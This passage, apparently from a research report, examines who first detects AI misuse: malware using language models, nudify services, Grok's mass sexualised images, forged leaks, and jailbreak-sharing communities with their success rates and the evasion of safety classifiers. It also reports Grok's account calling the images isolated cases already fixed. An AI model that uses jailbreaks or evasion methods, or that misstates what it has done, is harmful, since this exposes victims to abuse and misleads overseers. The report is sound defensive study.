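A shared pool of samples makes this kind of mistake easy. VirusTotal keeps a copy of each uploaded file, and analysts at other companies can search the collection for suspicious features, such as prompts inside a program, and download the matches. They get the file and a few details about its submission, but they don't learn why someone wrote it or whether it has reached a victim.

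Researchers could put a label in the file or tell VirusTotal what they have uploaded. Criminals could copy a label, so it wouldn't be proof on its own, but a named contact at a university would let an analyst check within a day.

ESET's original announcement had said that the samples appeared to be a proof of concept or unfinished work, and ESET later said that the university's account supported this view. It maintained that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. This is a fair defence of what ESET wrote. PromptLock showed that a freely available model could run much of a ransomware attack, so the warning correctly reported a weakness. But no criminal was involved, so anyone who took it as a sighting of misuse was mistaken.

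### The malware families Google reported

In November 2025 Google's threat-intelligence group described five malware families with some connection to AI. It had seen three in real operations and called the other two experimental, including PromptLock, whose academic origin was public by then. Another of the five, FRUITSHELL, contained prompts meant to get it past security products that use language models. Those prompts attack defenders' AI, so a count of five "AI malware" families overstates how many criminals were using a model to do harm.

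Ukraine's government computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported the most important of the five before Google did. It described the malware in July 2025 under the name LAMEHUG, and Google later called it PROMPTSTEAL. CERT-UA's investigation began after government bodies received emails that appeared to come from a ministry official. The attachment installed a program that used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for collecting documents and information about the computer. Both CERT-UA and Google linked the malware to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

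The first sign in this case was an ordinary suspicious email, and analysts found the AI component only when they examined the attachment. The program reached Alibaba's Qwen through Hugging Face, which hosts models from many developers, so Alibaba was poorly placed to notice the misuse. A government agency was better placed because the targets were government offices that reported to it.

PROMPTFLUX, the other experimental program, is closer to a case of a lab detecting misuse of its own model. It used Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus scanners would not recognise it. Google identified the program in June 2025, disabled the assets connected with it and published its account five months later. The program could not yet break into a victim's computer, so Google caught it before any known harm. An outsider who found the same file in July could not have known that Google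 had already acted.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026 it was clear that criminals used AI in attacks, and the open question was how much it had increased the number of attacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind.

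Japan's government had received some of the evidence earlier. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the reports don't establish what tools the attackers used. On 5 December, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation issued its own warning about campaigns that had been under way since at least October.

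These dates don't show who noticed first. Security companies were also tracking the rise, and a volunteer who saw a few unusual attacks in September might have had no reason to think they were part of a trend. Agencies and large companies can more easily detect such a change because they receive enough reports to compare months. But the British warning came about two to three months after the rise began, so individual sightings could help if someone collects them quickly.

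### A claim that practitioners got withdrawn

Security practitioners also help by challenging false alarms. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), a working paper from a cybersecurity group at the MIT Sloan School of Management, claimed that about 80% of the ransomware attacks it examined in 2024 came from groups using AI. Two of its authors were at MIT and two worked for Safe Security, which sells security products.

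In the autumn of 2025, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont publicly criticised the paper for attributing AI use to almost every major ransomware group without adequate evidence. It even included Emotet, a malware operation that had been inactive for years. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, also ridiculed the claim. MIT then removed the paper from its website, and one of its authors said the group was working on an updated version.

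The critics had followed these criminal groups for years, so they could tell without secret data that the description was wrong. Their criticism removed a figure that could have led companies and governments to prepare for the wrong threat, but it doesn't establish the true share of ransomware attacks that involve AI. That share may have been small in 2024 and could have grown a great deal since.

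### First finders compared

The table lists the first known public warning in each case. For the ransomware paper, the warning was about the claim itself.

| Case | First public finder | Type of finder | Signal | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakness in ClawHub | Jamieson O'Reilly | Founder of a security firm | His own harmless test | About when the first malicious uploads appeared |
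| Malicious OpenClaw add-ons | OpenSourceMalware and Koi | Community platform run by a professional; security company | Instructions inside the add-ons | About five days after the first upload |
| PromptLock | ESET | Security company | Samples on VirusTotal | No criminal attack took place |
| LAMEHUG, or PROMPTSTEAL | CERT-UA | Government agency | Emails to government bodies | After the attack had begun |
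| PROMPTFLUX | Google | AI developer | Malware that sent requests to Gemini | Before any known harm |
| Rise in AI-assisted attacks | Unclear | Agencies and companies both tracked it | More reported attacks and breaches | British warning two to three months after the rise began |
| Claim about AI's share of ransomware | Kevin Beaumont and other practitioners | Individual security researchers | Errors in the paper | Months after the paper appeared |

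No row clearly belongs to an unpaid amateur, but the table records only who published first, so amateurs may see threats first more often than it suggests. It omits the user who noticed the add-on on ClawHub's front page and the victims who wrote privately to McCarty. Security companies have blogs, press contacts and products to sell, so their discoveries are much more likely to be recorded. Koi, for example, released a tool for checking add-ons alongside its findings. Government agencies may know of an attack for months without disclosing it.

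The table also leaves out every threat that nobody reported. The criminal behind ClawHub's busiest account uploaded hundreds of nearly identical add-ons, including 28 versions of the same updater, and three organisations described the account within about two days. The add-on that earned commissions on financial advice worked as advertised for users, and it might still be there if Unit 42 had not gone looking. Careless or greedy attackers are overrepresented among known cases, which makes outside detection look faster than it is.

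## Open-source investigators and AI-generated images

People who sell or share AI-made sexual images are easier to find from outside than people who write malware, because they need customers or an audience. Many of the images come from "nudify" services, websites and apps that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. These services leave public traces when they advertise, collect payments and register web addresses. Investigators have used these traces to identify the operators and estimate how many people use the services. Most of these investigators are paid journalists or researchers, but any volunteer can access much of the material they use.

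### How Bellingcat traced four nudify services

Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) shows in unusual detail how open-source investigators work. It covers four services, Clothoff, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes, which had drawn tens of millions of visits in four months. Spanish police were already investigating images of underage girls made with Clothoff, but they may not have known who was making money from it.

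Investigators start by saving or recovering web pages, because operators change them. Undress and Nudify each used several near-identical addresses, which the investigators found in domain registration records and visited. The pages looked alike, and some Undress addresses forwarded visitors to Clothoff. Undress and Nudify listed Itai Tech as their company, and at first Clothoff seemed to belong to a different one. But older copies of at least three Clothoff sites, saved by Google, also named Itai Tech.

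Next, the investigators looked up which servers had hosted the sites. Some were on dedicated servers with few other sites, which is stronger evidence of a connection than shared hosting, where companies often put thousands of unrelated sites on one machine. One dedicated server held 35 domains with names such as "Clothoff" and "Undress", along with a copy of an unrelated AI writing site that the network used to disguise payments.

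Payments for Clothoff's service led to named companies. Its salespeople, known as dealers, told customers to buy video game keys from particular sellers on the marketplace G2A, then gave those customers credits for making images. One seller's profile named a Delaware company whose chief executive was an entrepreneur in Valencia. Another's named a New Zealand company, and official filings there showed that the same man held 96 of its 100 shares.

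The New Zealand filing matters because it is independent of the network's own claims. Much of what the network and its associates published was false. Clothoff sent a blog a portrait of its "CEO" that appeared to be AI-generated. One of the entrepreneur's companies advertised a partnership with Microsoft, which had no record of it. An investigator who relied on the websites alone could easily have accused the wrong company.

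Even with the filings, Bellingcat wrote only that the entrepreneur "may be behind" the network. The records tie him to sellers that took money for Clothoff, but they don't show that he ran the software that made the images. He did not reply to questions.

Before publishing, Bellingcat asked the payment and hosting companies for comment, and these requests also worked as misuse reports. PayPal deleted an account, Shopify disabled a site disguised as a computer repair shop, and Patreon suspended a page. G2A suspended the sellers and said it would report them to the authorities.

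Clothoff survived the loss of a few payment options, which probably did limited damage because it was already rotating among more than a dozen. Its main address received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. That was more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025.

### MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was a site where people published and discussed sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual videos of real people. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos depicting 3,800 people, according to university research cited in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

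In May 2025 Bellingcat, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the Danish outlets Politiken and TjekDet identified a Canadian pharmacist as a key figure behind the site, which was already notorious. They connected several online personas to him through traces that went back years.

MrDeepFakes closed on 4 May, a few days before Bellingcat published. A notice on the site attributed the closure to the permanent loss of a "critical service provider" and of data, according to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*. Bellingcat noted that the site closed soon after reporters approached the pharmacist for comment. Both explanations could be true, for example if the provider had heard about the investigation, but nobody has shown publicly why the provider withdrew.

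In July 2026, the forum LeakedBB also went offline within 48 hours of Bellingcat's request for comment, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Identifying the Crypto Entrepreneur Linked to Popular Forum Trading in ‘Leaked’ Nudes*. The forum traded leaked nude photographs, not AI-made ones. The man Bellingcat had contacted admitted owning a linked company but denied running the forum. The timing makes it more plausible that a request for comment can lead a site to close, though the Clothoff case shows that it doesn't always.

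This is skilled work. Kolina Koltai, who conducted the LeakedBB investigation, is a senior researcher and trainer at Bellingcat. In 404 Media's *Unmasking Deepfakes Kingpins (with Kolina Koltai)*, she discusses why it has fallen to journalists to find the people who run such sites.

### Counts of nudify sites, adverts and apps

Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 nudify websites by hand for Indicator in July 2025. They concluded from the sites' source code that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. They estimated that the industry earns up to $36 million a year. Platforms commission this type of analysis from their own teams or outside experts, according to Mantzarlis, who used to work at Google, so the companies could have found these customers themselves.

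A later count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online harms, found more sites. Its *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, 9 million of them on a single site. This doesn't show that the number of sites doubled in a year, because neither group claimed to have found them all and the two may have searched differently. The visitor total probably counts some people more than once, since someone who visits several sites would be counted on each.

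Indicator also searches Meta's public library of adverts, and by December 2025 had found more than 25,000 adverts for nudify tools on Meta's platforms that year. Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* credits the publication's reporting with getting thousands of adverts removed and contributing to Meta's decision to sue one company. But in September 2026 Indicator reported that Meta had let a network of identifiable advertisers run thousands more.

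Indicator reported that researchers tested 155 face-swapping apps from the Apple and Google stores and found that 109 could make sexual images of a person without their consent. Another 16 blocked some attempts but not all. Many of the apps were marketed as harmless fun, so a reviewer who read only the descriptions would have missed the problem.

App stores can repeat such a test in minutes, and they have acted on many of the reports. Apple and Google removed 43 apps that Indicator had flagged. Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven after a separate investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, *Dangerous by Design*. A Google spokesperson said the company investigates when someone reports a violation. That is a reasonable way to handle reports, but these apps had already passed the stores' own review.

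The first person to notice a fake is often someone who knows the victim. In August 2025, a public health professor in Liverpool learned from a colleague's email that he was apparently on TikTok. Someone had altered a video of one of his talks to make him seem to discuss an invented condition called "thermometer leg". The fact-checking organisation Full Fact traced the deepfakes of him and other academics to a supplement seller, and published its findings four months after the email in *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025).

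Children victimised at school may tell only friends, parents or teachers. Indicator and Wired mapped 88 reported school incidents in 28 countries, affecting more than 640 children. Indicator also cited a UNICEF estimate that sexual deepfakes had victimised as many as 1.2 million children in 11 countries. The figures cover different countries and kinds of abuse, but the gap between them is large enough to show that press reports capture only a tiny share of cases.

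### How many sexualised images Grok made

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users of X could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok's account to edit it, and Grok would post the result. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children. Requests surged after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Outsiders could count the images because the posts were public.

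Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who studies deepfakes, examined the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026. She identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or nudifying, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour combined, TechSpot reported, which makes Grok's rate about 85 times theirs.

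Three organisations made their own counts. AI Forensics, a group that audits AI systems, published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) two days before Bloomberg's article. Conger and colleagues at The New York Times used two AI models to sort the images, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample and used a statistical model to estimate the total.

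| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result | Public by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images | 5 January |
| Genevieve Oh | Images posted over 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour; 85% of images | 7 January |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days | 22 January |
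| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children, including people in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days | 22 January |

The percentages differ partly because the definitions differ. Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed for a cautious minimum, whereas CCDH included men, children and anyone in underwear or swimwear. None of the definitions required evidence that the person pictured had refused consent, which an image alone can't provide.

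Oh's estimate of the number of sexualised images was the right order of magnitude. Her rate works out to about 160,000 a day, compared with averages of 200,000 from the Times and roughly 270,000 from CCDH, both published at least two weeks later.

Her percentage is harder to reconcile with the other data. If 85% of the images that day were sexualised, Grok posted about 190,000 images. The Times's figure of 4.4 million in nine days works out at about 490,000 a day. Either Grok posted far fewer images than usual that day, or her collection missed many of them. A count over several days would have helped to settle this but would have come later.

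The larger projects were better suited to measuring rarer abuse. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338, according to a table reproduced by The Decoder. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the estimate could be too high and some images may not meet the legal definition.

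### What X and the regulators did

Many victims had already complained to X and received no answer, Fortune (2026) reported, so the counts did not alert the company to the problem. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, before Oh had finished counting. Her figures were more useful for rebutting the company's defence, because they showed thousands of images an hour. Grok's account had described the images as isolated cases and said that X had fixed the fault, according to heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*.

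On 8 January, one day after Bloomberg published Oh's count, X restricted Grok's image tool on the network to paying users. Several governments were also pressing the company, so it isn't possible to say how much her work contributed. The following week X said it would stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

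These changes did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could make more explicit images in private. Outsiders can't count those images and saw only a few, which users had shared through links that Google indexed. On 9 January, open-source investigators took 15 minutes to find two ways people were still using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, according to the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d*. AI Forensics was still finding images of suspected minors on 19 January and reported them to French regulators. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit fakes still on the platform.

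Regulators have moved much more slowly than X. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced another on 26 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, narrows the British case to illegal content and makes no finding yet. The European case was still undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect.

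European law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of the company's three reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". A regulator that relied on these reports would have had no warning about Grok, so outside counts were among the few independent measures available.

Such counts depend on access to posts. Conger and colleagues obtained their totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects data from X. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the organisation AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images on the platform.

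### AI-enhanced faces and fake news pictures

Open-source investigators make mistakes when they treat AI output as evidence. In 2025 and 2026, online sleuths tried to use AI tools to sharpen blurred pictures of suspects or reveal covered faces, and then named the wrong people. After a masked immigration agent killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people asked Grok to remove his mask. An invented face spread online with the name of a man who had nothing to do with the shooting.

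An image model cannot recover a face that the camera did not record. It fills the gap with plausible features based on its training images, and it may produce a different face on the next attempt. A sleuth who finds a real person resembling the result may mistake the match for confirmation, when the person only resembles an invented picture. Bellingcat avoided this problem by checking websites' claims against records that other people had created for other purposes.

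People also share AI-generated images of news events as though they were real. Indicator collected several examples in January 2026. The creator of one viral picture told the news agency AFP that he had made it with Google's Nano Banana Pro. A video made with OpenAI's Sora showed a fictitious British member of parliament demanding the capture of Israel's prime minister. In New York, thousands of people waited at the Brooklyn Bridge for New Year fireworks that nobody had planned, after fake images and careless articles spread the rumour.

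Volunteers can add to this kind of confusion by reposting a picture before checking it. Accounts that share the same picture are not independent sources if they all copied it from one post. Finding the earliest copy and asking whoever posted it where it came from does more to establish the truth than counting shares.

On X, volunteers write Community Notes to correct misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A note becomes public only if people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Like the Coalition's ten-scanner rule, this requirement makes false alarms less likely but takes time to meet, and a fake picture can reach most of its audience before enough people have rated the note.

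Notes are also a poor remedy for nudified images. Viewers often know that such an image is fake, and the victim needs the platform to remove it, not label it. At the rate Oh measured, volunteers would have had to agree on almost two notes a second.

### Planted documents

Forged leaks are a more serious problem for investigators because forgers design them for people who look for hidden information. In January 2026, a Reddit user who posed as a whistleblower at a food delivery company attracted a large audience. Indicator reported that the journalist Casey Newton exposed the hoax, partly by checking a picture of the supposed employee's badge. The picture contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images from its AI models.

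The watermark proved the image was fake only because the forger had used a tool that adds one. Finding no watermark proves much less, since a forger might have used another company's model or edited the picture by hand.

OpenAI described a more elaborate operation in October 2026. Russian operators had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators also ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know its purpose, so an investigator who phoned the centre could have spoken to someone who sincerely believed in its work.

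An official denial alone doesn't prove that a document is forged, because governments also deny genuine leaks. A denial may even persuade some readers that the document contains some truth.

A convincing badge or a long internal memo used to take some effort to forge, so having one was at least weak evidence that a source was genuine. AI has removed most of that effort, and groups that rely on leaks and posts now have to spend more time checking each document. Accepting material only from known contacts would shut out genuine whistleblowers who write only once. Officials can also dismiss a real leak more easily when everybody knows that leaks are easy to fake.

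Checks against outside records still work. A forger can write a contract between two companies in seconds, but cannot easily place a matching entry in an official company register or get a bank to confirm a payment that never happened. Dates can also expose a forgery, since a memo from 2023 should not mention a department that opened in 2025. Sometimes the problem is missing context more than deceit, as with PromptLock, and asking the likely author can resolve it.

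AI companies could help with cases that public records don't resolve. They could let trusted investigators submit suspected forgeries, then search their own usage records for matching text.

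## What studies of jailbreak-sharing communities show

Jailbreaks are much easier to check than suspected forgeries. People have posted them publicly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so laboratories could read them as easily as offenders could. Researchers have studied these communities by collecting posts, interviewing the people who write them and testing whether newcomers can write jailbreaks too. The most detailed work covers 2023 and 2024. *Blind Compliance* (2026) still describes jailbreaks as widely available inside these communities but little studied outside them.

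### The first year of public jailbreaks

The largest early collection is JailbreakHub, described in *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024). It contains 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawn from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers classed 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags. Of these, 469 came from Discord, 425 from Reddit and 509 from the websites.

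The figure of 1,405 is approximate. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly. But when Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reused the collection to train jailbreak detectors in *JailbreaksOverTime*, they judged its labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand.

At least 803 accounts posted jailbreaks, and 632 of them did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared about nine each. The busiest account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and moved on to newer models as they came out.

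Jailbreak sharing was less concentrated than work in the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, where ten people made 90% of the contributions. The 28 persistent accounts shared roughly 250 jailbreaks, less than a fifth of the total, so a laboratory that followed only those accounts would have missed most of the jailbreaks.

Many jailbreaks were variants of one another. Shen and colleagues sorted them by similarity into 131 families, most of them tiny. A typical small family came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days, while the largest families averaged 24 accounts and 208 days.

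A jailbreak's popularity was a poor indicator of how dangerous it was. The researchers tested 129 jailbreaks from the smaller families on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and 16 worked more than 95% of the time. Eight of those came from Discord.

### A public warning and a slow response

Shen and colleagues tested five jailbreaks from each of the 11 largest families. They combined each jailbreak with 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's policy restricted, and asked every question five times. Five jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest of these five had been online for over 240 days.

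The researchers also compared three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released during 2023:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Questions answered without a jailbreak | Average success, popular jailbreaks | Success of the best popular jailbreak | Average success, less popular jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% |

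The model already answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, because the restricted categories included political lobbying and legal advice, so the averages for March and June overstate the jailbreaks' overall effect. They also understate the effect on questions about illegal activity. The popular jailbreaks raised the March version's rate of answering those questions from 5% to 52%, and the best of them got an answer every time.

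OpenAI had plenty of public warning. The earliest of the large jailbreak families appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, but the June version of OpenAI's model was barely more resistant than the March one. The first tested version that stopped most of the popular jailbreaks came out on 6 November, almost ten months after the Reddit post.

OpenAI may have noticed within days and needed the rest of the ten months to find a fix that didn't make the model refuse ordinary requests. It couldn't delete a jailbreak from someone else's website, so the 240 days measure how long the text was available, not how long it worked. Shen and colleagues tested the versions that OpenAI offered to software developers, and ChatGPT may have had extra protection.

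The November fix was also narrow. The new version refused even a simple sum if the request came with a known jailbreak, which suggests that OpenAI had taught some part of the system to recognise the jailbreaks themselves. Light rewording raised the success rate of the most effective one from 48% to as much as 86%. Three of the less popular jailbreaks still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

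Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and FlowGPT, the website that had supplied the most jailbreaks. FlowGPT's security team opened an investigation. When the researchers submitted their paper, the only model developer that had acknowledged the report was LMSYS, a research group that had released an open model.

### Who writes jailbreaks, and why

Far more people try to jailbreak chatbots than post about it. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* reports a survey from the summer of 2024, in which about 28% of people in the UK who used a chatbot at least weekly had tried to get an answer it had refused to give. About a third of UK adults were weekly users at the time, so roughly one adult in ten had tried this. The paper questions whether "jailbreaking" is the right word for what is mostly people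 exploring a new technology.

Successful jailbreaking didn't require much expertise, at least against older models. For *Don't Listen To Me*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper, Yu, Liu and colleagues recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking as low and half as high. Their task was to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. Each received a $15 gift card for taking part.

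Most of the novices began by asking directly for the story, which never worked. Many, but not all, later succeeded. The self-rated experts succeeded more often and got more detailed answers. Letting people use ChatGPT to help write jailbreaks made no statistically significant difference.

The novices' attempts were more varied than those of the experts, most of whom imitated public jailbreaks. Some novices found an approach missing from the categories that Yu and colleagues had drawn up from 448 jailbreaks on forums and websites. However, the experiment used one request and a model that is now very old, so it is weak evidence of how easily a novice could jailbreak a current one.

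Even then, AI models could also produce new jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues built a system that used an AI model to repeatedly revise failed jailbreaks, and it got 729 of 766 to work.

The best source on motives is the interview study by Inie and colleagues, who spoke to 28 people in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Most attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. One described getting absorbed for an hour or two in something they hadn't meant to try. Another asked for a fight scene between two fictional characters, got a story in which the characters discussed their feelings and hugged, and found it more entertaining than a fight.

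Reputation also mattered to participants. One participant's post of ChatGPT rewriting a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales* reached 100,000 people. Some wanted work; one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

Many participants were also worried about harm. One wanted to dispel the idea that OpenAI's chief executive had the technology under control, and to show people that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately." Others hoped to stop developers from building unsafe products.

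These motives affect what a community is likely to report. People who jailbreak for fun tend to choose funny or shocking requests, such as getting a chatbot to recommend cannibalism, and these may not be the most dangerous. Several participants doubted that offensive language, which attracted the most press attention, was the most serious harm. People who want an audience also have a reason to publish immediately instead of telling the laboratory first.

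Most participants kept no orderly record of their attempts, and much of the community's knowledge was in screenshots scattered across several platforms. A laboratory that found one of these screenshots might not be able to tell when the jailbreak first worked or on which model version.

Inie and colleagues approached the most active people in public discussions, then asked them to suggest others. They defined the activity they studied as non-malicious, and acknowledged that participants were unlikely to admit to crimes. Their results explain why hobbyists post jailbreaks but can't show how many readers had worse intentions.

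### A report and a tool at once

A jailbreak post usually contains a working attack, whereas a report of an ordinary software flaw may only describe the problem, so an offender still has to write the attack. The laboratory needs the exact text of the jailbreak to reproduce the weakness, but an offender can use the same text to exploit it. Many shared jailbreaks are also universal, meaning one text unlocks a wide range of blocked requests, so other people may be able to use a jailbreak written to get a rude poem for much more harmful requests.

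One participant in the study by Inie and colleagues argued for publicising attacks, because developers need to know that an attack exists before they build products it could break. Another had received a complaint that publicising jailbreaks was turning them into a craze. The first argument is sound, but it mostly supports describing the weakness and its possible consequences, which can show developers what not to build without giving everyone else a ready-to-use jailbreak.

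There is clear evidence that criminals are interested in jailbreaks, but much less evidence that public jailbreaks have helped them. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that matched AI-related search terms, and read more than 3,000 of them closely.

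Forum members began discussing jailbreaks within months of ChatGPT's release, along with "dark AI" services such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safeguards. Many members asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of whether these tools were useful. They concluded that accounts of jailbroken models teaching people to hack are overstated, partly because newcomers learn from other members and value their company. Most of the AI use they found involved ordinary commercial products, and they saw encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm.

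A lack of discussion is only weak evidence that criminals weren't using jailbreaks, because someone with a working jailbreak has little need to talk about it. The threads also predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in autumn 2026.

More recent evidence comes from people selling access. In August 2026, Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reported on Kriminal, a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals. Kriminal had a public price list and appeared in Google's search results. Researchers at the security vendor ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. A month later, Markovic described the Luciferus service as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude.

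These services suggest that some offenders would rather pay than search forums for a jailbreak that still works. They don't show where the sellers get their jailbreaks. A crime that investigators could trace to a particular public post would be much stronger evidence, but tracing it would usually require the laboratory's usage records.

### How quickly public jailbreaks stop working

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its built-in resistance can be months behind the latest jailbreaks. A laboratory can update a separate safety classifier much more often. To test how much frequent updates help, Piet and colleagues built an artificial stream of chatbot traffic covering February to December 2023, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests.

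Some of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked. The researchers used archived vote counts to estimate how popular each jailbreak was on a given day, and put the popular ones into the stream more often. The hobbyists' votes therefore helped show which attacks a laboratory was likely to face.

A classifier trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first but 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly reduced the share it missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with one ordinary request in 1,000 wrongly flagged. After the first month, the classifier was retrained on its own labels instead of new human ones. This worked as well as having people label everything, because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones.

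This method fails when a jailbreak is completely new, because the classifier labels it as harmless and then trains on that wrong label. Outside reports are most valuable in these cases, while a report of one more variant of a familiar jailbreak adds almost nothing. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the classifier, so a determined attacker could probably evade it more often than these figures suggest.

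By 2025 most public jailbreaks seem to have worked poorly. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 weaknesses that online communities had shared between January and May that year and tested them on nine commercial models. Discord was the source of 42.9% of the weaknesses. The success rate was only about 1% to 3%, depending on the source platform.

This rate isn't directly comparable with the 69% that Shen and colleagues measured on the March 2023 model, because the two studies used different questions and different definitions of success. The rate may be low because the laboratories fixed the weaknesses before the test, or because many of the posts never worked. None of these studies followed individual jailbreaks day by day from the first post until they failed, so there is no good figure for how long a public jailbreak now lasts.

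Laboratories that test jailbreaks automatically can benefit from public ones even when the success rate is low, and they have used them almost from the start. According to Inie and colleagues, a few prolific jailbreakers kept online collections that model developers consulted when they urgently needed people to test their safeguards. Some professionals whose job was to attack models built their first set of methods from Twitter posts. Laboratories now also pay for jailbreaks through bounties, which gives them reports that offenders can't read.

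### Where the communities went

In 2023, jailbreak sharing had already begun to move from Reddit and Discord to websites such as FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues found most of their jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord until August, but from September more than 75% came from such websites. Jailbreaks typically reached the websites 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, so a laboratory that watched only the websites would have seen them about three weeks late.

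Reddit's ChatGPTJailbreak forum grew from about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it to more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025. PiunikaWeb, a small technology news site, reported on the day of the ban that Reddit's notice cited a rule against interfering with the normal use of Reddit, and that members apparently had no warning. It also reported that many moved to Discord and that some took their jailbreaks to decentralised platforms, which no single company can shut down. Nobody appears to have counted since then how many members moved or how many stopped.

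Laboratory staff can join Discord servers too, but they have to find them and get an invitation, and search engines don't index the conversations. Jailbreaks can also take longer to spread from there. In 2023, one family of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to public websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found that, to avoid detection, users had asked one another not to share it on public platforms. One family isn't enough to establish a typical delay, but a laboratory that relied on public pages could lose months of warning in a case like this.

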